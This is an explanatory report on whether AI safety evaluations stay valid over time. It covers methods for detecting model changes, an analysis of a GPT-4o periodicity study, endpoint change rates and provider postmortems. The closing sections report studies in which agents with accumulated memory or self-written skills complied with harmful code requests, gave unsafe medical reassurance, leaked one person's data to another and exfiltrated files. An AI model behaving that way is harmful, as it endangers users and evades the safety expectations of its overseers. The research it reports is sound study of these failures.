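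*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead compares measured features of the text, such as its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary. It applies the standard two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each feature. Because testing many features makes a false alarm more likely, it divides the significance level by the number of tests.

### Tracking log-probabilities

A sampled token reveals little about the probabilities behind it. If a token's probability rises from 50% to 51%, it takes thousands of samples to notice. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities, or log-probabilities, of the likeliest tokens along with the response. Chauvin and colleagues use these in a much cheaper test:

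1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with its log-probabilities.
2. Repeat this N times on each date. Their benchmark experiments used N = 10.
3. If a token appears in some of the lists but not in others, fill each gap with the lowest log-probability in that list, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log-probability on each date.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. This is the test statistic S.
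6. Find the p-value with a permutation test.

The prompt "x" can detect changes to the model even though it is unrelated to medicine or safety, because fine-tuning and similar changes usually alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts the output probabilities for almost any input. Longer prompts improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The main limitation is access to log-probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, only 23% of those that responded returned them.

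### Tracking border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice, and send them at a temperature at or near 0.

Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% each, and a small update raises one logit by 0.01. At temperature T, that token's new probability is 1/(1 + exp(−0.01/T)). This is 50.25% at T = 1, 52.5% at T = 0.1, 73% at T = 0.01 and 99.995% at T = 0.001, so the update is much easier to detect at low temperatures. If the top token's logit had instead been a full point higher than the other's, that token would have had almost all the probability at T = 0.01 both before and after the update, and the test would not detect the update.

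Suppose the gap between two tokens' logits changes by a small amount δ. The squared signal-to-noise ratio per sample is then about p(1 − p)δ²/T², where p is the probability of one of the tokens and T is the temperature. If the logits are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T falls towards zero. If they differ by a gap g, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like exp(−g/T), which outweighs the growth of 1/T², and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens and almost every direction in which the weights might change.

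Exact ties should almost never occur among real numbers, but limited numerical precision creates them, and noise from batching then makes the output flip between the tied tokens even at T = 0. So the noise that rules out exact comparison also helps evaluators to find border inputs. The procedure is:

1. Send many short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature. Keep those that produce more than one first token.
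2. Send each of these prompts 50 times and record the tokens that appear.
3. On the later date, send each prompt a few more times.
4. Report a change if a token appears on one date but not on the other.

With only one border input, this rule would cause many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three later samples all show the same token 25% of the time, which looks like a change. With five independent border inputs, the chance that this happens on all five is about 0.1%. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used five prompts in their experiments and averaged a measure of the difference in token frequencies.

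The evaluator has to be able to set the temperature and see the first token, so the method fails if a provider hides the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. After the model changes, the evaluator has to search again, because one model's border inputs are hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for another model.

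### How the methods compare on TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare such methods. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models, 290 in total, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. Some versions were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, either by training the whole model or by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The fine-tuning examples are ordinary conversations with GPT-4, which makes the changes realistic and hard to notice. Other versions have a fraction of their weights deleted or random noise added to every weight.

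The researchers used each method to compare a model with itself 1,000 times and with each altered version 1,000 times. They scored the methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test of an altered model gives a larger statistic than a randomly chosen test of an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In 2026 they repeated this with nine models and a wider range of changes. The costs below are for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

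| Method | Access needed | TinyChange run | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark (100 algebra questions) | Text | 2025 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 2025 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 | Text | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border-input tracking | First token, temperature control | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

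The scores from the two years aren't directly comparable, because the altered models differ. Even within 2025, the difference in AUC between log-probability tracking and the repeated benchmark is uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944) overlap heavily. The difference in cost is much clearer, at a factor of more than 2,000.

Log-probability tracking also did better on the smallest changes. It kept an AUC of at least 0.9 with about 0.1% of the model's weights deleted, while the repeated benchmark needed about 6% deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half of them deleted. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and border-input tracking scored 0.87 on the same task. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect in the 2025 run. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times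 less than an ordinary step.

An AUC of 0.9 is too low for hourly monitoring. Running a test every hour means 8,760 tests a year, so at the 5% level it would produce about 438 false alarms on a system that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to monitor commercial endpoints, comparing one day's hourly samples with the next day's and requiring a jump of at least 12 standard deviations. Even with this strict rule, they flagged 37 suspected changes.

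In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) handle repeated testing by adding up the evidence across tests, using a method that lets them check the total as often as they like. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. They also tried kinds of change that TinyChange leaves out, such as new serving software and a different temperature setting. Their monitor caught every change at the next hourly check except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks.

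### What a pass means

If a test finds no significant change, the system may still have changed by less than the test could detect. Suppose an evaluator finds 8 failures in 400 prompts in June and 8 in another 400 in December. The estimated change is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, so the failure rate could have nearly doubled from 2%. The evaluator should report this interval, because "no significant change" alone doesn't show how precise the test was.

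A pass also covers only the probes the evaluator sent. If the provider adds a filter that blocks questions about drug doses, the response to "x" may stay exactly the same. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens responses at busy times, which might not affect the first token. A provider could even recognise the test prompts and treat them differently, though it would risk its reputation if caught.

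Finally, the test compares behaviour on two dates, so a pass does not rule out a temporary change between them. Tests on April 15 and April 21 would have missed Anthropic's four-day change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### What a rejection means

A rejection is evidence that the distribution of responses differs between the two dates, but the cause may be harmless. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish such changes from a new model either.

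The size of the statistic is also a poor guide to how much the change matters. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with differences in accuracy on a set of coding problems and found that MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in those differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of models had a large MMD but almost the same accuracy because both models usually failed, but in different ways.

A single fine-tuning step on an ordinary conversation violates time-invariance, so a test that detects the step is correct to reject time-invariance. But the step is very unlikely to noticeably change the rate of harmful medical answers. The hospital only needs that rate to stay about the same, so if it discarded an evaluation every time a sensitive test rejected, it would discard many results that were still accurate.

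### Fingerprints or direct re-measurement

Log-probabilities, border inputs and text samples serve as fingerprints of the system that can reveal small changes with few requests, but they don't show whether the changes affect safety. Repeating the evaluation measures safety directly, but it takes thousands of requests to detect even a doubling in the rate of a rare failure.

Gao and colleagues' method can be adapted to either purpose. If the evaluator replaces the similarity score with a check of whether each response is correct, the test detects only changes in accuracy. Harmless changes in wording then don't affect the result, but the test loses the sensitivity that came from comparing the whole text.

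Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking as a cheap alarm that prompts a more thorough investigation. This makes sense for the hospital if the chatbot's provider gives it the necessary access. Hourly fingerprints would cost a few dollars a year or less, and when one shows a change, the hospital could repeat the safety evaluation with enough requests to detect an increase that matters. It would need to take the first fingerprint at the time of the original evaluation in June. Otherwise, it would have nothing to compare a December fingerprint with and could only measure the harm rate again.

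## Does a model version that is meant to be fixed keep behaving the same?

Many providers offer model snapshots, which are dated versions that they present as unchanging. A developer who requests gpt-4o-2024-08-06 should keep getting that version of OpenAI's GPT-4o after newer ones come out. If the hospital's chatbot runs on a snapshot, time-invariance is a more reasonable assumption than for a product that the provider updates freely. But the snapshot's name identifies the weights, and the provider can still change the hardware and software that run them and how requests are routed.

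### One physics question every three hours

In *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) directly tested the time-invariance of that GPT-4o snapshot. Every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, they sent it the same physics question ten times, with the same system prompt and a temperature of 1.

The question comes from the German Physics Olympiad. A battery can light a bulb for a time t, and the model has to select the correct statements about how long two batteries can light two bulbs in four circuits. Only statement D is correct. The model gets 0.25 points for each statement it correctly selects or leaves out, so an answer of "A" scores 0.5 for leaving out B and C. In pilot tests GPT-4o had sometimes solved the problem and sometimes failed, so its score could rise or fall.

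The researchers lost nine of the 702 time points to a technical fault and filled them in with the overall average. The other 693 gave 6,930 answers with a mean score of 0.632.

They first looked for a steady drift and found no statistically significant one. The fitted slope was 0.000165 points per day (p = 0.303), which adds up to only about 0.014 points over the whole period, although the uncertainty allows for a drift of up to about 0.04. The published slope is positive but its t-statistic is negative, so the direction of any drift is unclear.

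They then looked for rhythms using Fourier analysis, which writes a series as a sum of sine waves and measures the power of each, roughly its contribution to the variance:

1. Average the ten scores at each time point.
2. Cut the series into overlapping segments of 175 points, or about 22 days.
3. Calculate the power at each frequency in each segment, and average over the segments. This gives 88 frequency bins, spaced about 0.046 cycles per day apart.
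4. Shuffle the time points 1,000 times and repeat the calculation, to see how much power each bin has when the order is random.
5. Call a bin significant if its real power is higher than in 95% of the shuffled series.

Tschisgale and Wulff expected a daily cycle whose strength changes over the week. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one gives

cos(2πt)·cos(2πt/7) = ½cos(2π(1 − 1/7)t) + ½cos(2π(1 + 1/7)t)

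where t is in days. The result has no power at 24 hours. Instead it has two "sidebands", with periods of 28.0 and 21.0 hours. A daily cycle that isn't a smooth sine wave would also have components at 12 and 8 hours, with sidebands of their own.

Six bins passed the threshold:

| Period | Cycles per day | Power | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.137 | 0.000251 | Weekly cycle |
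| 5.5 days | 0.183 | 0.000210 | Weekly cycle, spread into the next bin |
| 30.9 hours | 0.777 | 0.000224 | Sideband of the daily cycle |
| 21.0 hours | 1.14 | 0.000271 | Sideband of the daily cycle |
| 9.6 hours | 2.51 | 0.000229 | Sideband of the 12-hour component |
| 8.6 hours | 2.79 | 0.000207 | Sideband of the 8-hour component |

The six powers add up to 0.001392, which is 20.3% of the variance of the averaged scores. The sum of the six waves spans 0.139 from its lowest point to its highest, or about 14% of the scale. The researchers concluded that the effect was too large to be a statistical artifact, and that the assumption of time-invariance is questionable even for a fixed snapshot.

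### How much of this is sampling noise?

Sampling noise alone would make the averages vary almost exactly as much as they did, so the 14% swings are little evidence that testing on a different day would noticeably change an evaluator's result. The following calculation uses only Tschisgale and Wulff's published figures and is not part of their analysis.

The individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.260, so their variance is 0.0676. If GPT-4o's behaviour did not depend on the date or time of day, the average of ten independent answers would have a tenth of this variance, or 0.00676. The averages in the study had a standard deviation of 0.0829, which is a variance of 0.00687. Sampling noise therefore accounts for about 98% of the variation in the averages, leaving less than 2% for rhythms, drift and everything else.

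Even that 2% excess may be due to chance, because a variance estimated from about 700 points has a standard error of about 5%. The nine filled-in points could have lowered the published variance slightly, but correcting for this would raise the excess only to about 3%.

A real periodic share of 20.3% is hard to reconcile with these figures, because it would leave a variance of only 0.0055 for sampling noise, which should come to 0.0068. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the remaining 80% to sampling noise but don't compare it with the amount that ten answers per time point should produce.

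The six significant bins are also close to what chance would give. With no rhythm, 5% of the 88 bins, or 4.4, would pass the threshold on average. If the bins were independent, six or more would pass about 28% of the time. But neighbouring bins are correlated, which makes clusters such as the 7.3-day and 5.5-day pair more likely.

The heights of the peaks also look like noise. With these settings, pure noise of the observed size would have an average power of about 0.00012 per bin and exceed about 0.00021 in 5% of bins. The six peaks range from 0.00021 to 0.00027. Noise would produce a peak as high as the highest one in a little under half of such experiments.

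Noise appeared to explain 20% of the variance because the method selects the bins that happen to be high and adds up their power. Four bins of pure noise that only just passed the threshold would add up to about 0.00084, which the same formula would count as 12% of the variance.

The published share of the variance is also inconsistent with the amplitudes. A sine wave of amplitude A has a variance of A²/2. The amplitudes that Tschisgale and Wulff list for the six waves, between 0.0144 and 0.0165, give a combined variance of about 0.0007. That is 10% of the total variance, half the published share. Either the share is twice as large as it should be or the amplitudes are too small by a factor of about 1.4.

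The match between the peaks and the predicted rhythm doesn't add much evidence, because a peak at almost any frequency would have matched. Daily and weekly cycles with all their harmonics can produce power at any multiple of 1/7 of a cycle per day. Every frequency is within 0.071 cycles per day of such a multiple, which is less than two frequency bins, and the researchers accept a displacement of nearly two bins for the 30.9-hour peak.

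One of the explanations also contains an arithmetic error. Tschisgale and Wulff give the sidebands of the 12-hour component as 10.6 and 9.2 hours, close to the observed peak at 9.6 hours. But the sideband frequencies are 2 ± 1/7 cycles per day, which correspond to periods of 12.9 and 11.2 hours. The observed peak is eight bins away from the nearer sideband.

Average scores differed by weekday and hour, with the highest on Wednesdays at 9:00 German time and the lowest on Tuesdays at 3:00. But there are 56 combinations of weekday and hour, each with about 125 answers, so each average has a standard error of about 0.023. We would expect the highest and lowest of 56 such averages to differ by about 0.11 by chance.

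The study still provides evidence about large effects. If the expected score had risen and fallen by 0.04 in a simple 24-hour wave, the power near 24 hours would have been about 0.0008, three times the highest peak in the table. The study found no significant peak near 24 hours, so a strong, regular daily cycle on this question is unlikely, although the data can't exclude a weaker or less regular one.

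Tschisgale and Wulff published their data and code, so anyone can repeat the analysis. A better significance test would compare the highest peak in the real spectrum with the highest peak in the spectrum of each shuffled series, wherever it falls. This would account for the 88 chances to find a significant peak.

They also cite two earlier comparisons over longer gaps. In one, GPT-4o's scores on some physics problems differed significantly between samples taken six weeks apart. In the other, several models' performance on radiology questions changed across three monthly tests. Neither comparison was designed to find a repeating pattern, and a single change to the system between tests could have produced either result.

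Their advice to evaluators is reasonable whether or not the cycle exists. They recommend collecting at least ten answers every hour for a full week, or at least 1,680 answers per question. The average will then cover the whole of any cycle, and if there is none, spreading the same number of requests over a week costs nothing extra.

### The same snapshot's log-probabilities

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that server load might cause a rhythm. When many people are using a model, a provider might save computing power in ways that could make answers worse, such as shortening prompts, sending some requests to a lower-precision copy of the model or choosing tokens from a smaller vocabulary. Scores in the study were generally higher from 6:00 to 18:00 in Germany, when North America is asleep for much of the time. The researchers call this reasoning speculative and propose running the same test on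 a locally hosted model. If server load is the cause, the rhythm should disappear there, because no other users compete for the hardware.

In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same snapshot on OpenAI's service from June to December 2025, a period that includes the whole physics experiment. They sent it the letter "x" every hour and flagged no change.

This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't replace the snapshot with a substantially different model during the physics experiment. It is almost no evidence for or against a daily rhythm, because the detector compares the average of 24 hourly samples with the average of the next 24. Suppose a token's log-probability is −1.0 for twelve hours by day and −1.2 for twelve hours at night. Every 24-hour window then averages −1.1, wherever it starts, so the difference between successive windows is zero. A daily sine wave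 of any size also gives a difference of zero.

A weekly cycle would not cancel out in this way, since a window covering Sunday would differ from one covering Monday. But Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only if the average difference in log-probability was both greater than 1.0 and unusually large for that endpoint. A difference of 1.0 means a token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so a weekly cycle would have to be very strong to be flagged.

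The two studies are therefore compatible. The log-probability detector couldn't have picked up a daily rhythm, and the physics experiment probably found only noise, although it could have detected a strong rhythm. Averaging the hourly log-probabilities by hour of the day might show whether a rhythm exists, because they contain far less random variation than sampled answers.

The same study also contains a small but clear failure of the shift test. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests sent to its GPT-4.1 models through the OpenRouter gateway if they asked for fewer than 16 output tokens. A request for one token got an answer before that hour and an error message after it, though the same request still worked on OpenAI's own service. This interface change would matter little to a hospital that asks for long answers, but it shows that a system can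 change without triggering a log-probability detector.

### How often endpoints change

A customer needs to know whether an endpoint served the right model to begin with before asking how often it changes. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers with the weights Meta had published for four of its Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave a different distribution of responses from the published weights.

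Their criterion was fairly strict, because an endpoint failed only if its responses differed significantly, at the 1% level, from those of both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version in at least five of ten repeated samples. Where they used three sets of prompts, they divided the significance level by three. All four Perplexity endpoints and three of Amazon's four failed, while every endpoint at Azure and Together AI passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, and the team reports that it did not share the results with any provider before publication. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

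These results concern premise 1 of the hospital's inference, that the evaluators tested the system users reach. They don't measure change over time. An endpoint that has served a compressed copy of Llama since its first day could be time-invariant, but evaluators who tested Meta's original weights would have tested a different system.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for a year). Using the criterion described above, they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year.

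If changes happen at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that an endpoint goes t years without one is exp(−λt). At the average rate of 0.86 changes per year, this is exp(−0.86 × 0.5) ≈ 65% for six months and 42% for a full year.

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at the same rate everywhere. The first assumption roughly fits the data. Each endpoint was under observation for an average of 2.7 months, so we would expect changes on about 33 of the 189 endpoints, compared with the 29 that Chauvin and colleagues found. The second assumption does not fit, as the figures for individual providers show:

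| Provider | Endpoint-years | Changes flagged | Chance of none in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 33% |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 39% |
| Azure | 1.6 | 2 | 54% |
| Crusoe | 1.1 | 1 | 63% |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 65% |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 66% |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 84% |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | at least 80% |
| Hyperbolic | 1.8 | 0 | at least 43% |
| DeepSeek | 0.1 | 0 | too little data |
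| All | 42.8 | 37 | 65% |

For providers with no flagged changes, the table gives a lower limit at 95% confidence, calculated from an upper bound of 3/n changes per year after n endpoint-years without a change. OpenAI's record is unlikely to be luck. At the average rate, its endpoints would have had about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. The overall figure of 65% is therefore a poor guide for any particular customer, since a hospital using an OpenAI snapshot had much better odds of avoiding a change than one using Fireworks, at least in 2025.

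The model's name is not enough to determine the odds of a change either. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure but none in OpenAI's own snapshot during the same months.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each hosting company decides how to run these models, so their behaviour can change even though the published files don't. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about their findings, xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

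In their later study of border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues found a higher rate of change, detecting changes in eight of the 53 endpoints they monitored for 23 days. Each day, they sent each endpoint five prompts, three times each. They compared that day's first tokens with the original ones using total variation distance, which is 0 if the tokens appear in the same proportions and 1 if the two sets share no tokens. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

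This is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. At this rate, only about 30% of endpoints would go six months without a change. But eight events are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be from about 1 to 4.7 per year. The two studies also monitored different endpoints, with detectors that respond to different sizes of change.

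One of the eight changes has a public explanation. According to Together AI's changelog, on January 29, 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two other changes, to the dated version DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have had a similar cause, since Together AI had redirected that version to DeepSeek-V3.1 a few days earlier.

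The 65% figure is best read as the chance that a typical endpoint in the log-probability study went six months without a large, lasting change in its answer to "x". Neither this figure nor the others measure the chance that an old evaluation has become wrong, because the detectors can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones.

### Faults behind an unchanged name

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without meaning to. In September 2025 Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three overlapping faults that had made some of its Claude models' answers worse over the previous weeks. All three were in the infrastructure that runs the models, and customers used the same model names throughout.

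The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

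Some users had much more trouble than others because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. This resembles the earlier example of a provider that permanently assigns each account to one of two configurations. An evaluator with one account could send thousands of requests and learn only about the servers that answered them.

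Such a fault is hard to detect. Suppose the wrong servers had doubled a harm rate of 0.4%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise only to 0.403%. Even at the peak, when 16% of requests were affected, it would be 0.464%, and repeating a 1,000-request evaluation would almost certainly miss the difference. A user whose requests kept going to a wrong server would face a rate of 0.8%. Hourly fingerprints wouldn't help much either. If each of 24 daily requests had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, none would reach one on 82% of days.

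The second fault came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to servers using TPUs, Google's AI processors. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

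The third error was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and a workaround for another error had been hiding it. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and engineers added the workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the software that selects tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed the error in the shortcut, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. Whether it failed could also depend on which operations ran before it and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

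This third fault matters for daily rhythms because batch size depends on how many requests arrive together. A fault that appears only at certain batch sizes could therefore make answers worse at busy times. This could happen without anyone deciding to save computing power, so it is compatible with Anthropic's denial that it ever reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Such a fault would make the mechanism that Tschisgale and Wulff suggest more plausible, but it isn't evidence that one occurred at OpenAI.

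The faults also varied by platform. Requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, and made up less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The output corruption did not affect either service. In those weeks, two customers using a model with the same name could have had different experiences, depending on which company they bought it from.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the degradation that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token need not lead to a wrong final answer. The company also said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems occurred. It said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Getting the same score on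 a repeated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that no such fault is present.

The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 came from changes to the product's settings, instructions and code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, lists two changes besides the short-lived instruction to be less wordy. From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used a lower default level of reasoning effort, to reduce delays. From March 26 to April 10, a fault made it discard most of its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour.

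The three changes began and ended on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. According to Anthropic, the API that other companies' software uses to reach the models was not affected. If so, a hospital whose chatbot used the same models through the API would have seen no change, while programmers using Claude Code had problems for weeks. Anthropic's statement is the only evidence customers have that the API was unaffected, and some weren't convinced that the problems were over. Fortune (2026) quoted one who, after reading the explanation, said that Claude Code had still been barely usable in the previous few days.

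In both years, users noticed problems before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. Programmers can easily notice when code fails to run. Complaints would be a weaker safeguard for the hospital, because a patient who gets a slightly worse answer about a drug dose may be unable to tell.

Providers' public notices can help, but they may contain too little information to act on. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident on its status page, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), covering three parts of its API. In the first update, the company said only that it was investigating a potential issue. "Degraded performance" can mean slow or failed responses as well as worse answers, so a customer relying on an earlier evaluation could not tell from the notice whether the model's behaviour had changed.

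## How do memory and knowledge of the date affect the test?

A system can fail the shift test even though its mechanism hasn't changed, because whatever it has stored also affects its output. Evans and Moon teach this with a delay line, a device that holds each input for a fixed time and then outputs it. Suppose a delay line has two cells that start at 5 and 7 volts, and we feed it 1, 2 and 3. It outputs the stored voltages first, so the output is 5, 7, 1, 2, 3.

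Delaying the input by one step makes it 0, 1, 2, 3, and the output becomes 5, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3. But delaying the original output by one step gives 0, 5, 7, 1, 2, 3. The results differ because we delayed the input but not the stored voltages. If both cells start at zero, both procedures give 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, and the delay line passes.

In general, we can describe a system with memory by two rules:

s(n + 1) = f(s(n), x(n))

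y(n) = g(s(n), x(n))

The first rule updates the stored state s after each input x, and the second produces the output y. If neither rule depends on the step number n, the outputs from any step onward depend only on the state at that step and the inputs from then on. So two runs with the same inputs are guaranteed to match only if they start from the same state.

A system with memory can still be time-invariant, because x in the definition is the whole stream of inputs. If we delayed everything the system had ever received, we would delay its stored state too, but evaluators can delay only the requests they send.

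### New accounts and old accounts

Some assistants save facts about a user for later conversations, and some agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) save notes, tools or written procedures. This saved information is all part of the initial state.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot stores a memory of each patient. Evaluators test it from a new account in June and from another new account in December, and the results match. This is a proper shift test, but it doesn't cover a patient who joined in June and has six months of stored memory by December. If the evaluators reused their June account, its memory might include the June test, and the two runs would then start from different states.

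Memory can raise the harm rate even if the rules never change and patients ask the same kinds of questions every week. Suppose a new account has a harm rate of 0.4%, and each week the chatbot has a 5% chance of saving something misleading, which raises the account's rate to 2%. After 26 weeks, 1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 74% of accounts contain something misleading, and the average rate is about 1.6%. An account opened in December still starts at 0.4%, so the rate depends on the account's age, not the date. This doesn't contradict Gray's lemma, because a patient's requests begin when the account opens, and a stream with a beginning isn't stationary.

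### What accumulated memory does to agents

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through a set of software problems for three rounds and write down strategies it could reuse. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights were the same. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

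In a second experiment, they wrote 40 case histories by hand, each recording past actions and the feedback on them. In one medical case, the agent only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Seven models gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average, compared with 0% without memory. They built the cases to look for this problem, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it would in practice.

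The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and sent the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so a tester who stopped at round 50 would have had no warning. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

Saved tools can also cause failures. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, where the agent could build a tool for the first task and reuse it in a riskier second one. On average, the second task went wrong 65.5% of the time. But the saved tool itself caused only 24% to 48% of these failures, depending on the model. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool unsafely, so those failures can't be attributed to the stored state in the same way.

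Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, came close to running a shift test from aged states:

1. Replay the first part of a long history of ordinary office work, so that the agent builds up a memory.
2. Freeze the memory and send 40 test requests, without saving anything from them.
3. Send the same requests to the same model with no memory.
4. Count a violation if the response with memory is unsafe, the response without it is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to the memory.
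5. Repeat with a history that is 200 interactions longer.

One of the histories simulated a medical practice, with about 4,000 interactions and 13 overlapping patient stories. Violations generally increased as the memory grew. On the simulated histories, violation rates reached about 30% to 50% for memory designs that search widely through the past, but often stayed at 10% to 20% for a design that favours recent material. One recurring failure was using information from one person's thread in a reply to someone else.

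These rates are from a stress test, since the researchers chose requests that had caused a violation in a pilot run. The rates for randomly chosen requests were lower but showed the same upward trend. The measure counts harm that memory adds but not harm that it prevents, so it isn't the net change in the behaviour rate.

It is less clear whether ordinary use is enough to make an agent's saved procedures dangerous. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reset everything between tasks except the agent's library of skills, which are procedures it has written for itself. An agent given a malicious task might save a routine that sends private files to an outside address, then follow that routine later during a harmless task. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method they tested saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session of harmless tasks. The rate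 of harm in that session averaged 13.1% but fell to 1.5% when the researchers replaced the earlier malicious tasks with harmless ones.

The two studies are compatible because the office memories in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study already contained private information, which an agent could leak without being attacked. A hospital could prevent leaks between patients by keeping a separate memory for each patient, but each memory could still affect later answers for that patient.

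Memory can also improve an agent. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) compares a computer-use agent that builds up a library of skills with the same agent whose library stays empty. The growing library helped in some kinds of software, but not consistently. So we can't tell which way an agent's behaviour has changed just from knowing that it has accumulated memory.

### Assistants that remember what users believe

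For a hospital chatbot, a more likely problem is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. They gave the model either the full conversation or short notes extracted from it by one of three commercial memory systems. They measured how often the model switched from the correct answer it had given without any history to the one that fit the user's mistake.

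On moral questions, this happened to GPT-5.2 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from the memory system Mem0. With notes from the other two systems, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. The notes tended to keep the user's mistaken belief and drop the context that corrected it. A model can therefore behave differently on two accounts with the same history if different software stores that history.

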